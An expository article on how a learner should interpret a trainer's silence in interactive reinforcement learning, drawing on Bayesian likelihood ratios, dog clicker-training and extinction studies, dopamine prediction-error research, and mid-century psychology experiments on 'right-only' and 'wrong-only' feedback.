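# Learning from withheld reward: implicit feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

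## What a trainer's silence can tell a learner

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) teaches a program or robot (the learner) by watching it act and judging what it does, usually by pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". The term "learner" can also cover a dog or a schoolchild. Trainers let many actions pass without comment, so the learner has to decide what, if anything, the silence means. The action may have been fine and needed no remark, it may have been wrong and the trainer only gives praise, or the trainer may have been distracted. A learner that interprets silence correctly gets information even from actions that received no feedback, but one that interprets it backwards drifts towards the behaviour the trainer wants to eliminate.

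### Rewards from a program, feedback from a person

In ordinary reinforcement learning no person needs to be in the room. The learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward; then a new situation comes up. Its policy is the rule that says which action to take in each situation (or with what probability). By trial and error it looks for the policy that brings in the most reward over time, which in symbols means the largest expected value of

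r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their running example. The situation is the picture on the screen, the actions are the moves of the player's figure, and the reward is the score, which changes so seldom that the game ranks among the hardest for such learners.

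But someone has to write the scoring rule, and few people could write one for a well-tidied kitchen, even though they would recognize such a kitchen when they saw it. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who often cannot do what the athlete does but can still give helpful feedback. A person's feedback can replace the programmed reward or supplement it, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, count both arrangements as interactive reinforcement learning. When the trainer is silent, a learner that also receives a programmed reward, such as a game score, still gets some information about the task, while a learner that relies on the trainer alone has only the silence to learn from.

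### Zero, missing, silent

Silence is a step at which the trainer could have given feedback but didn't. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reactive feedback, which people give because the system asks for it, from proactive feedback, which they volunteer. Silence occurs mostly where feedback is voluntary, and Metz and colleagues note that non-engagement can be taken as silent agreement. That reading can be right for some trainers, but for others silence signals disapproval, as the arithmetic below shows.

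Before the arithmetic, it helps to clear away two other things that look just like silence in a learner's records.

A reward of zero is a measurement of what a move is worth. Cui and colleagues built a small driving game, Robotaxi, in which a bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car, and gets 0 for every other move. When the bus crosses an empty square, the learner observes that the move is worth nothing. A game can therefore give 0 for almost every move without hiding any information about its rewards.

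An observation is missing when a reward exists but the learner cannot see it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The learner sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. If it doesn't push the button, it still receives the reward but doesn't see it, so the best policy is to walk to the large coin and never push the button. A learner that recorded the unseen reward as zero would conclude that the large coin was worthless.

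Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that when a human supervisor goes home, the rewards stop arriving but the task stays the same, since she would still give the same rewards if she were there. They therefore represent an unseen reward with the symbol ⊥ rather than a number. Their learner estimates rewards only from those it has seen. If an action's reward has never appeared after enough attempts, the learner assumes that it is the lowest possible, as a precaution rather than because it treats the missing reward as a punishment. In their example, one path leads to gold bars and another to something the learner can never observe, either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The learner takes the gold to avoid the possible snake, although it has no evidence that the snake is there.

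A trainer's silence is informative only if the trainer is present, has watched the action, and tends to speak or stay quiet depending on whether the action was right. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) takes as its motivating example a dog trainer who gives treats and rarely punishes. Silence from such a trainer mildly suggests that the action was wrong, but if a trainer only ever scolds, silence suggests that the action was right.

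A trainer's feedback can be recorded as a single number, with +1 for praise, −1 for a scolding and 0 for silence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system that did much the same, using +0.5, −0.5 and 0. But as Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing*, it is unclear what the learner should do with the zero. Zero is higher than −1, so the learner might keep its action, but it is also lower than +1, so the learner might try another. The right choice depends on the trainer's habits, which the number doesn't record.

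### When silence is evidence

Philosophers have argued over a related problem, the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the motto is usually false. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a dog does not bark, and Holmes soundly infers that the intruder was someone the dog knew, because the dog was more likely to bark if a stranger was there than if not. Stephens's other example is clean snow around a cabin, which is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to sweep away bear tracks. The snow would then be clean whether or not a bear had come, so it would not be evidence either way. Clean snow is also not evidence for someone who never looked outside.

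Put a trainer in place of the dog and the rule carries over. Silence is evidence about an action only if the trainer is more likely to be silent after a correct action than after an incorrect one, or less likely. Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation:

odds that the action was correct, given silence = odds beforehand × (probability of silence after a correct action ÷ probability of silence after an incorrect action)

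The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of silence. Silence favours "correct" if the ratio is above 1 and "incorrect" if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the learner should not change its belief. The evidence is stronger the further the ratio is proportionally from 1, so ratios of 10 and one-tenth are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Statisticians call the same quantity a Bayes factor when they compare two hypotheses, and *Replication of null results* notes that a value close to 1 is no evidence for either.

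In an invented example, a pupil gets 60% of answers right, and a teacher who mostly marks mistakes leaves 98% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones unmarked. Out of 1,000 answers, 588 of the 600 right ones and 40 of the 400 wrong ones go unmarked. An unmarked answer therefore has about a 94% chance (588 ÷ 628) of being right. The likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 10, which means a right answer is 9.8 times as likely as a wrong one to go unmarked.

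Suppose the same pupil gives the same answers to a teacher with the opposite habits, who ticks most right answers and passes over most wrong ones. She leaves 10% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones unmarked. The unmarked answers are now 60 right ones and 392 wrong ones, so an unmarked answer has a 13% chance of being right. A pupil who mistakes this teacher for the first will be about 94% sure that it is right.

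The ratio depends on the teacher, but the conclusion also depends on the pupil. Suppose a beginner gets only 10% of answers right. A blank from the teacher who marks mistakes is still strong evidence, and it raises the probability that an answer is right from 10% to 52%. Even so, the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A learner early in training is in roughly this position.

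A teacher's inattention weakens the evidence from silence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the teacher who marks mistakes never opens half of the papers, and the pupil cannot tell which half. A right answer now comes back blank 99% of the time and a wrong one 55% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, down from 9.8 when the teacher read every paper. If an answer had a 60% chance of being right beforehand, a blank now raises that chance to 73% instead of 94%. Most human trainers presumably produce both informative silences and missing observations.

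Weak evidence can also add up. If the teacher decides independently each time whether to comment, the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 2 becomes 8 after three blanks on the same answer. They don't multiply if the blanks share a cause. If the teacher never opened any of the three papers, for example, the pupil learns nothing more from the second and third blanks than from the first.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the trainer's habits, which it usually does not. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a similar problem. A shopper smells no durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and is ready to conclude that the shop has none. Then he wonders whether his nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin to check. A learner can make a similar check by looking back at actions it already knows to be right or wrong and counting how often the trainer stayed silent after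 each kind.

### Four training strategies

A training strategy is a trainer's habit of giving or withholding explicit feedback, meaning rewards and punishments. Loftin and colleagues classify strategies by whether the trainer usually (more than half the time) responds to correct actions and whether the trainer usually responds to incorrect ones. A balanced trainer usually responds to both. A reward-focused trainer usually rewards correct actions and stays silent after incorrect ones, while a punishment-focused trainer usually punishes incorrect actions and stays silent after correct ones. An inactive trainer rarely responds to either.

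The teacher who ticks is reward-focused and the teacher who marks mistakes is punishment-focused. With two more invented teachers to complete the set, and the same 60% pupil:

| Strategy | Right answers left blank | Wrong answers left blank | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a blank answer is right | Rough operant match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 1 | 60% | R+/P+ |
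| Reward-focused | 10% | 98% | 0.10 | 13% | R+/P− |
| Punishment-focused | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 94% | R−/P+ |
| Inactive | 98% | 98% | 1 | 60% | R−/P− |

Labels such as "balanced" and "reward-focused" are less precise than the ratio between how often a teacher leaves right and wrong answers blank. A teacher who leaves 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones blank counts as balanced, yet one of her rare blanks lowers the probability that the pupil's answer was right from 60% to 27%. Another who leaves 45% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones blank counts as reward-focused, but a blank from her lowers that probability only from 60% to 55%. Loftin and colleagues, who turn these habits into the parameters of a formal model, note that a learner will skip the silent steps if it assumes its trainer is equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions. Skipping them is safe but wastes any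 information the silence carried.

The last column of the table comes from behaviourism, the branch of psychology that studies how reward and punishment shape what animals and people do. B. F. Skinner used the term "operant conditioning" for changing how often a voluntary behaviour occurs through its consequences, and textbooks divide it into four categories. Reward makes a behaviour more frequent and punishment makes it less frequent. "Positive" means adding a stimulus and "negative" means removing one, so neither word means good or bad here. Giving a dog a treat is positive reward (R+), and taking away its favourite toy is negative punishment (P−). Scolding the dog is positive punishment (P+), and switching off an unpleasant noise when it sits down is negative reward (R−).

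Loftin and colleagues rightly say that a trainer's silence only roughly matches the categories of negative punishment and negative reinforcement. Withholding a treat is closer to extinction, where a reward that used to come stops coming, than to negative punishment, because the trainer hasn't taken away anything the dog had. Similarly, a trainer who refrains from scolding hasn't stopped anything unpleasant, as negative reinforcement would require. Both categories describe things that happen to the learner. Since nothing happens during a silent step, its meaning has to come from what the trainer does at other times.

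### The other "implicit feedback"

Loftin and colleagues call the information in a trainer's silence implicit feedback. The name is confusing because much of the field uses it for something else. Cui and colleagues use it for the smiles, frowns, head shakes and tones of voice that people produce without meaning to instruct anyone, and they mention that others use it for silence. In their experiment, 17 people watched the Robotaxi bus drive badly, and their pay depended on its score. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings with the game's objects disguised and tried to work out from the participants' faces which kind of object was worth most. Five did better than random ranking would, but only one did so by a margin that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

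A trainer who presses no button may still smile or scowl, which gives the learner two separate sources of information, the silence and the facial expression. A camera helps only with the expression, which is visible but hard to interpret because a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration.

Brain signals are also called implicit feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up and place objects from rewards decoded from a person's neural responses. It did about as well as with a detailed programmed reward. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), most systems of this kind detect only the brain's response to an error, and when they detect none, they treat that silence by default as either approval or no feedback. Whether approval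 is the right guess depends on how often the detector misses a real error and how often it raises a false alarm, which together determine the likelihood ratio of its silence.

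## Dogs whose treats are withheld

A dog trainer who works with treats is usually reward-focused, so her silence is evidence that the dog made a mistake. Dogs learn from such trainers, but they may not be using the silence as evidence. A simpler possibility is that a missing treat lowers the reward the dog expects from the action it just took.

### Click, treat or nothing

Many trainers use a clicker, a small plastic device that makes a short, sharp sound. When the dog does the right thing, the trainer clicks and then gives it a treat. The click means nothing to the dog at first, so the trainer has to "charge" it by pairing it with food. In *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed*, Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues (2020) did this by asking pet dogs for things they already knew, such as sitting, and following each correct response with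 a click and a treat. They repeated this five times, which earlier studies had found was enough for the click to become a learned signal that a treat is coming. The trainer can click while the dog is still sitting, whereas the dog may be on its feet again by the time she has found a treat.

The idea goes back to B. F. Skinner. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research (Dorey and Cox, 2018), describes how a magazine journalist challenged Skinner in 1952 to show that it worked on a pet dog. Within 20 minutes he taught a Dalmatian to jump up a wall, using a camera flash instead of a click.

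Few dogs will perform a new trick in full by chance, so trainers reward steps towards it, which is known as shaping. Cimarelli and colleagues wanted their dogs to put both front paws on a wooden board. The experimenter might begin by clicking when a dog looked at the board, then when it stepped towards it, sniffed it or put one paw on it. Once a dog had moved on to a later step, the earlier one no longer earned a click. During shaping, trainers therefore withhold the click both after clear mistakes, such as wandering off, and after behaviour that earned a treat earlier.

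It is less clear that the clicker itself speeds up learning. Dorey and Cox count five controlled studies of clickers and similar signals, four of which found no faster learning. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with untrained dogs and found no reward method clearly better than another. Auburn University's *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (2025), however, reports that dogs learning to find an odour needed fewer trials with a clicker and a ball than with the ball alone. The difference may be due to distance, which can delay the reward. Dorey and Cox point out that in most of the earlier studies the food came straight after the response, so there was no delay for the click to cover.

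### An expected treat that doesn't come

On the value account, a dog carries an expectation of how much reward each response will bring, and every outcome moves that expectation. In symbols,

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the expected reward, r is the reward that actually comes, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the dog learns. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse.

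Let a treat be worth 1 and no treat 0. A dog that has always had a treat for offering its paw has V = 1. If the treats stop and α = 0.2, the first omission gives an error of −1 and V falls to 0.8. The next gives an error of −0.8, and V falls to 0.64. After five omissions the sequence is

1 → 0.80 → 0.64 → 0.51 → 0.41 → 0.33

Each omitted treat lowers the dog's remaining expectation by a fifth, so the drops get smaller. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward stops.

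The formula also implies that withholding a treat has no effect when the dog didn't expect one. If a puppy has never had a treat for barking at its lead, V is 0, r is 0, and there is no error to learn from. The puppy would stop barking only because something else, such as sitting, had begun to earn treats.

There is good physiological evidence for this kind of signal, though it comes from laboratory animals rather than dogs. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), a review, reports that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, fire more when a reward is better than predicted, fire less when it is worse, and don't react when it is exactly as predicted. If a reward arrives late, their firing dips at the moment it was due and rises when it comes. Nothing happens in the outside world at the moment of the dip, so the dip must depend on what the animal expected.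 The review matches this pattern to the error term in the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of learning. The formula above is the simplest case of that model.

*Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports recordings from 44 dopamine neurons in rats. Firing dropped when an expected reward failed to arrive, most strongly at the start of a block of trials, and the drop faded as the rats got used to the new arrangement. This pattern is consistent with a shrinking prediction error. The effect is clearer across the group than in single cells, since only 7 of the 44 neurons showed a statistically significant change after omissions, compared with 13 after unexpected rewards.

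This may be partly because these neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so their rate cannot fall far. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) acknowledges this limit but argues that the pause is still a strong signal because almost all the neurons pause together. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) sets out the usual interpretation, that the negative error lowers the value of whatever cue led the animal to expect more.

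*Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) describes dopamine neurons in rats that do the reverse, firing more when an expected reward fails to come. The resulting rise in dopamine coincided with the rats actively switching their behaviour towards the next chance of a reward. A missing reward therefore seems to push an animal to try something else as well as lower its expectations, but the formula covers only the lowered expectations.

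### The missing treat as a message

The other account is that of Loftin and colleagues, who treat a withheld treat as a message about whether the response was correct.

Suppose a trainer never rewards a wrong response and rewards 90% of right ones. The trainer then withholds the treat after 10% of right responses and all wrong ones, so an omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If a dog thought a response was equally likely to be right or wrong, getting no treat should lower its estimate that the response was right to 9%. This is true even for a response the dog has never tried before, whereas under the value formula, it would learn nothing from the omission.

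When reward is intermittent, meaning that the trainer rewards only some correct responses, each omission is weaker evidence that the response was wrong. If the trainer rewards only 30% of correct responses, an omission follows 70% of them and the ratio is 0.7. The same dog should then lower its estimate only from 50% to 41%.

This bears on a well-known finding, mostly from laboratory animals, that behaviour which earned a reward only some of the time takes longer to extinguish than behaviour which earned one every time. A dog that gets scraps from the table once a week will beg through a good many dinners without them. The two accounts make different predictions here:

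| Right responses that earn a treat | V when treats stop | V after five omissions | Likelihood ratio of one omission | Likelihood ratio of five omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

Under the formula, V settles near the average reward and then shrinks by the same proportion whatever the earlier schedule was. V starts lower and stays lower for the dog on 30%, so if anything that dog should give up sooner, which is the opposite of the finding. The simple value account therefore can't explain the finding, though more elaborate versions may do better. The message account predicts the correct direction. If the trainer decides independently each time whether to reward, the dog on 30% needs about seven omissions to get as much evidence as the dog on 90% gets from one.

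Clicker studies offer some indirect support. Smith and Davis (2008) taught dogs to touch a traffic cone with their noses and then stopped the food. Dogs trained with a clicker still heard it after each touch, while the others got nothing. The clicker hadn't made training faster, but dogs that still heard it took roughly 40 trials to stop touching the cone, compared with roughly 25 for the others (converted from the study's logarithms). Dorey and Cox suggest that less had changed for the dogs that still heard the clicker, which may have made it harder for them to notice that the food had stopped for good.

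The result also fits the value account. If the click had become rewarding in itself, r was still above zero without treats, so V would fall more slowly. The result is also inconsistent across studies. Auburn University's detection dogs also kept going longer after training with a clicker, but two studies of horses that Dorey and Cox review, one with 48 animals and one with 60, found no such difference. A better test would be to train dogs with different proportions of treats, then stop the treats and measure how long each group carries on.

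Cimarelli and colleagues varied how often a treat followed a click, though to answer another question. Most trainers say every click should bring food, while others think a dog pays more attention if some clicks don't. Fifteen dogs got a treat after every click and another 15 got one after 60% of clicks. The 60% group reached the criterion after a median of 32.5 clicks and the 100% group after 39.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and individual dogs needed anywhere from 8 to 194 clicks.

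The message account predicts this result. The experimenter clicked for right responses in both groups, so the dog already knew it was right when the treat failed to appear, and the missing treat carried no information about correctness. But the result is also compatible with the value account, since a 60% chance of sausage is still better than none. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

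Dogs may be able to tell a trainer who refuses them a treat from one who fumbles it. GPB and Michigan Public (2021), two American public radio stations, reported on an experiment in which a woman behind a glass partition either pulled a treat back on purpose or failed to hand it over by accident. Each time, the treat ended up on the floor by her seat, where the dog could walk round and take it. Dogs waited longer to do so after a deliberate refusal. One of the researchers thought this might suggest that they understand intention, "at least in this simple set-up". Clive Wynne, who studies dogs at Arizona State University and had no part in the work, was sceptical. Even if dogs do understand intention, the experiment doesn't show that they take a refusal as a judgement of their behaviour, because they had not done anything right or wrong.

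### What withholding costs the dog

Extinction is popular with trainers because it avoids punishment, but it is still unpleasant for the dog. Jakovcevic, Elgier and colleagues (2013), in *Frustration Behaviors in Domestic Dogs*, use "frustration" to mean an animal's reaction when a reward it had reason to expect is missing or smaller than usual. They put dried liver on a high shelf where 45 pet dogs could see it but not reach it, and had a woman stand beside it. In three two-minute trials she gave a dog a piece each time it looked at her face for at least a second. In three more trials she stood in the same place, looked at the dog and gave it nothing.

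The dogs looked at her for an average of 19.7 seconds in the last rewarded trial and 44.2 seconds in the first unrewarded one. By the third unrewarded trial, the average had fallen to 17.2 seconds. An initial surge like this when rewards stop is called an extinction burst. Neither account predicts it, since one withheld treat should make the dog expect less or doubt its response more. Some of the surge may come from the test itself, because in the rewarded trials the dogs usually looked from her face to her hand whenever she reached for the liver, and in the unrewarded trials she never reached for it.

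Bursts matter in practice because owners give in to them. An owner who opens the door when the dog scratches harder than usual has rewarded harder scratching and put scratching on an intermittent reward schedule.

Other behaviour changed as well:

| Behaviour | Dogs showing it in the last rewarded trial | Dogs showing it in the unrewarded trials |
|---|---|---|
| Moved more than a metre away | 0% | 44% |
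| Lay down | 2% | 29% |
| Walked about | 4% | 61% |
| Sniffed | 51% | 84% |
| Whined, barked or made other sounds | 2% | 41% |

The right-hand column covers three trials and the left-hand column only one, so the dogs had more time to do each of these things in the right-hand column. But Jakovcevic and colleagues also found significant changes between the last rewarded trial and the first unrewarded one alone. A more serious weakness is that no comparison group kept getting liver for all six trials, so boredom or tiredness could account for some of the lying down and wandering off. The test is also harsher than ordinary training, where a dog that misses a treat for a mistake can usually earn the next one. These dogs were still doing the right thing and had no way to earn another piece.

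Cimarelli and colleagues looked for a subtler harm with a test of optimism. Their dogs first learned that a bowl in one place always held food and a bowl in another never did. Then the experimenter put the bowl somewhere in between. The faster a dog approaches the bowl, the more it seems to expect food.

Dogs that had received a treat after only 60% of clicks were slower to reach the middle position than dogs that had received one after every click. The phrase "pessimistic-like affective state" in the paper's title refers to this result. But when the researchers adjusted each dog's time for how fast it ran to the full and the empty bowl, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that the adjustment hid a real effect, because the 60% group was also somewhat slower to the empty bowl. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the result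 depends on which of two reasonable measures is used.

### A sound for "wrong"

If silence is ambiguous, a trainer could replace it with a no-reward marker, a word or sound in a neutral tone that means the dog has made a mistake and no treat is coming. Professional trainers are divided on these markers. *Should You Ignore Your Dog’s Mistakes?*, a Bay Woof article by a trainer who used to use them, lists Jean Donaldson and Victoria Stillwell among those who use them and Ken Ramirez and Denise Fenzi among those who don't. The objections are that it is hard to mark every mistake at the right instant or to keep disappointment out of one's voice, and that sensitive dogs may stop trying.

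In *Training a New Trick Using No-Reward Markers*, Rotenberg (2015) taught dogs a new trick, playing a tone after each mistake in one group and ignoring mistakes in the other. The dogs whose mistakes she ignored reached a higher level of performance, and the two groups showed signs of stress equally often.

If right responses reliably earn a treat, a dog that gets nothing can already tell that it almost certainly made a mistake. The tone then adds little information, and the dog has to learn what it means while also learning the trick, which may explain Rotenberg's result. A marker used only for mistakes should help more when the trainer rewards only 30% of right responses, because a missing treat is then weak evidence of a mistake. Rotenberg's result doesn't bear on that case, and it comes from a single master's thesis.

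Dorey and Cox describe an experiment with dwarf goats that had the opposite result. The goats had to pick matching shapes on a touchscreen. One group heard a tone and got water when they were right, and heard a different tone when they were wrong. The other group heard no tones and got water only when they were right. The goats that heard tones needed fewer trials to reach the target accuracy, but because they heard one for both right and wrong answers, it's unclear which tone helped.

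### Treats and scoldings compared

Loftin and colleagues cite dog trainers' experience that using rewards alone causes fewer side effects than punishment, and they expected people to prefer rewards when training computer programs too. Studies of dogs broadly support the claim about side effects, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of giving no feedback.

*Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026), a systematic review, covers two recent comparisons. Vieira de Castro and colleagues filmed training classes and sorted 92 dogs by their trainers' methods, which were reward-based for 42 dogs, aversive for 28 and mixed for 22. Dogs in the aversive group showed more signs of stress in class, had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterwards, and were more pessimistic in a bowl test like the one above. The mixed group fell in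 between. Casey and colleagues compared 50 matched pairs and found that dogs trained with two or more aversive methods were slower to approach bowls in ambiguous positions.

The researchers did not assign dogs to training methods in either study, so the groups may have differed in other ways, for instance because owners of difficult dogs turn to harsher methods. Dogs in reward-based classes presumably miss plenty of treats, yet they showed the least stress. This suggests that any frustration caused by withholding treats in ordinary classes is milder than the effects of aversive training, but neither study measured that frustration separately.

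An older and much larger survey has the same problem of cause and effect. Hiby, Rooney and Bradshaw (2004), in *Dog training methods*, handed out 600 questionnaires in Hampshire and Cambridgeshire, mostly to people walking their dogs. Of the 364 returned, 326 were usable. Owners described how they had taught seven everyday tasks, rated their dog's obedience and ticked off problems such as barking at people. About 20% had used only rewards, 10% only punishment and 60% both.

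Owners who used rewards for more tasks reported more obedient dogs, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Punishment had no significant relation to obedience, but owners who used it for more tasks reported more problems, with a correlation of 0.17. Both correlations are weak, and the owners were rating their own dogs. Hiby and colleagues also note that the dogs' behavior could have influenced how owners trained them, since owners have more occasion to reward an obedient dog and to punish a troublesome one.

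The survey can't show whether withholding a treat works. When owners said they ignored a dog for chewing or stealing, Hiby and colleagues filed the answer under "miscellaneous", along with putting newspaper on the floor for toilet training. So an owner in the "reward only" group might have ignored mistakes or done something else that counted as neither reward nor punishment.

The answers show how much an owner's habits depend on the task. For teaching a dog to sit, 75% of owners reported using rewards and fewer than 1% punishment. For stopping it from stealing food or objects, 84% reported punishment and 7% rewards. Silence after a dog responds to "sit" therefore suggests that the response was wrong, while silence as the dog walks past food suggests that it was right to leave the food alone. Most of these owners used both methods, so many were probably reward-focused for one task and punishment-focused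 for another. A learner that used a single likelihood ratio for everything a person taught would misinterpret some of that person's silences.

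## People told only "right" or only "wrong"

An experimenter can explain to a person what silence means, or deliberately leave it unexplained, but nobody can explain a missing treat to a dog. Experiments on people can therefore separate the information in silence from how the learner interprets it. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1950s. They gave people a simple choice task and varied only what the experimenter said after each choice. One group heard "right" after correct choices and "wrong" after errors. A second heard only "right", with nothing after an error, and a third heard only "wrong", with nothing after a correct choice.

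The experimenter gives balanced feedback to the first group, reward-focused feedback to the second and punishment-focused feedback to the third. Unlike most trainers, she never omits feedback that her strategy calls for. Silence therefore always follows an error in the right-only group and a correct choice in the wrong-only group. A participant who knows this can tell whether each choice was correct, whichever group they are in. Yet the right-only group usually learned more slowly than the other two.

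### Is "wrong" the stronger word?

Buss and Buss (1956) found this gap when they asked people to work out a rule for sorting cards. *The Effects of Reward and Punishment on Children's Visual Observing Behavior* (Morrison, 1974) reviews their work and the experiments that followed. The first participants were adults, and nobody told them what silence meant. Buss and his associates explained the gap by differences in reinforcement, meaning each outcome's power to change what a person does next. In their account, "wrong" was a strong reinforcer, "right" was a much weaker one, and silence had no effect.

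As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose "right" is worth +1, silence 0 and "wrong" −4, and people learn faster when the gap in value between a correct choice and an error is larger. The gap is 5 for the group that hears both words, 4 for the wrong-only group and 1 for the right-only group. The first two groups should therefore do about equally well and the third should lag behind, which is roughly what happened.

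Bourne objected in 1966 that the wrong-only group had simply received more feedback, because beginners make many errors. Someone guessing among four options would hear "wrong" three times out of four in the wrong-only group, but would hear "right" only once in four in the right-only group. Siegel and Downey (1970) tested this objection in *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback*, with 40 college students, 20 in each group, who had to work out what defined a concept. They gave both groups the same amount of feedback and expected the difference in performance to disappear, but the wrong-only group still did significantly better.

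So the number of spoken words doesn't explain the gap. But Siegel and Downey's result doesn't show that "wrong" is the stronger word, because the two groups could have interpreted silence differently.

In 1959, Buchwald found evidence that silence isn't neutral. In his experiments, it worked like a punishment for people told only "right" and like a reward for people told only "wrong". His data also suggested that the two words were equally strong. Spence got similar results in 1964 and concluded that silence acquires its meaning more slowly, or less completely, when paired with "right" than with "wrong". By 1969 there was a stronger claim, that the silences, not the words, produce the difference between the groups.

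### What each signal rules out

A question with four options, only one of them correct, shows why the silences matter. The experimenter keeps repeating the question, and the learner picks A first.

| Group | If A is correct | If A is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hears both words | "Right" rules out B, C and D | "Wrong" rules out A |
| Hears only "right" | "Right" rules out B, C and D | Silence rules out A |
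| Hears only "wrong" | Silence rules out B, C and D | "Wrong" rules out A |

To a learner who knows the code, the three rows contain the same information. "Right" is more informative than "wrong" because it rules out the other three options, while "wrong" rules out only one. In the wrong-only group, silence means "right", so it is the more informative signal.

Such a learner never repeats an error. The correct option is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth one it tries, so it makes an average of 1.5 errors per question in every group. The groups come apart only when learners misinterpret silence:

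| What the learner does with silence | Errors per question, hearing only "right" | Errors per question, hearing only "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ignores it and guesses again | 3 | 3 |
| Takes it to mean "right" | Repeats its first error forever on three questions in four | 1.5 |
| Takes it to mean "wrong" | 1.5 | Abandons the correct option whenever it finds it |

The second row is the nearest equivalent to a neutral silence. A right-only learner that ignores silence has a one-in-four chance on every guess, so it makes three errors on average before it first hears "right". A wrong-only learner that ignores silence keeps guessing among the options it hasn't ruled out, and makes each of the three possible errors exactly once. Ignoring silence doubles the errors in both groups, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

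Only the third row shows the gap the psychologists found. People who take silence to mean "right" do as well as possible when they hear only "wrong" and very badly when they hear only "right". Real learners are less consistent, and some eventually work out the code, which would turn a permanent failure into slower learning.

### Explaining the silence

If misinterpretation causes the gap, telling people what silence means should close it. In 1966, Spence told some children what silence meant but not others. The children learned a list of eight pairs of short, familiar words, with one correct word in each pair. According to Morrison, Spence then looked at what a child did on the next trial after each outcome.

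In the wrong-only group, silence after a correct choice was as effective as "right" in getting children to repeat the choice, whether or not they had received instructions. In the right-only group, silence after an error was as effective as "wrong" in getting instructed children to switch words, but less effective for uninstructed children. A fairly high percentage of the uninstructed right-only children repeated all their earlier choices, including those followed by silence.

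This is the best evidence against the idea that "wrong" is simply a stronger word. The instructions changed only what children knew about silence, yet they removed the right-only group's disadvantage. Across studies that used spoken feedback, Morrison also found that the gap appeared repeatedly when children had no explanation of the silence and didn't appear when they had a full one. The gap also didn't appear when Hamilton deliberately confused children about silence in 1969, perhaps because the wrong-only group lost an interpretation that had happened to be correct.

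Uninstructed children in a right-only group can discover that silence means "wrong" only by abandoning a choice that met with silence and then hearing "right" for a different one. A child who thinks silence means "right" has no reason to abandon the choice, so the mistake persists. In a wrong-only group, a child who mistakenly takes silence to mean "wrong" switches to the other word in the pair and hears "wrong" for that one too. Since one of the two words must be correct, the child soon has evidence that silence did not mean "wrong". This difference could explain why silence acquired its meaning more slowly in Spence's right-only groups.

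### The blank trials law

Levine, Leitenberg and Richter proposed in 1964 that the mistake reflects a general habit, which they called the blank trials law. According to the law, people who have had no instructions about blank trials, on which the experimenter gives no feedback, treat them as if they had heard "right". This habit would help the wrong-only group, for whom no feedback does mean "right", and hinder the right-only group, for whom it means "wrong".

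Levine also used blank trials to find out what people were thinking. *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) describes the procedure. A person chooses repeatedly between two items that differ in four features, such as colour, size and letter. Each feature has two values, and the rule is to always choose one of them, such as the large item, so there are eight possible rules. In a 1966 experiment, Levine gave feedback on the first trial and every fifth trial after that, with four blank trials in between.

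Four two-way choices can produce 16 patterns. In an earlier version, Levine arranged the items so that eight of these patterns each matched exactly one rule and the other eight matched none. Someone who stuck to "large" through four blank trials would produce the pattern for "large", so Levine could identify the rule from the choices alone. The method depends on people keeping the same rule in mind while the experimenter says nothing. If they took each silence to mean "wrong", they would keep changing rules, and their choices would often match no rule.

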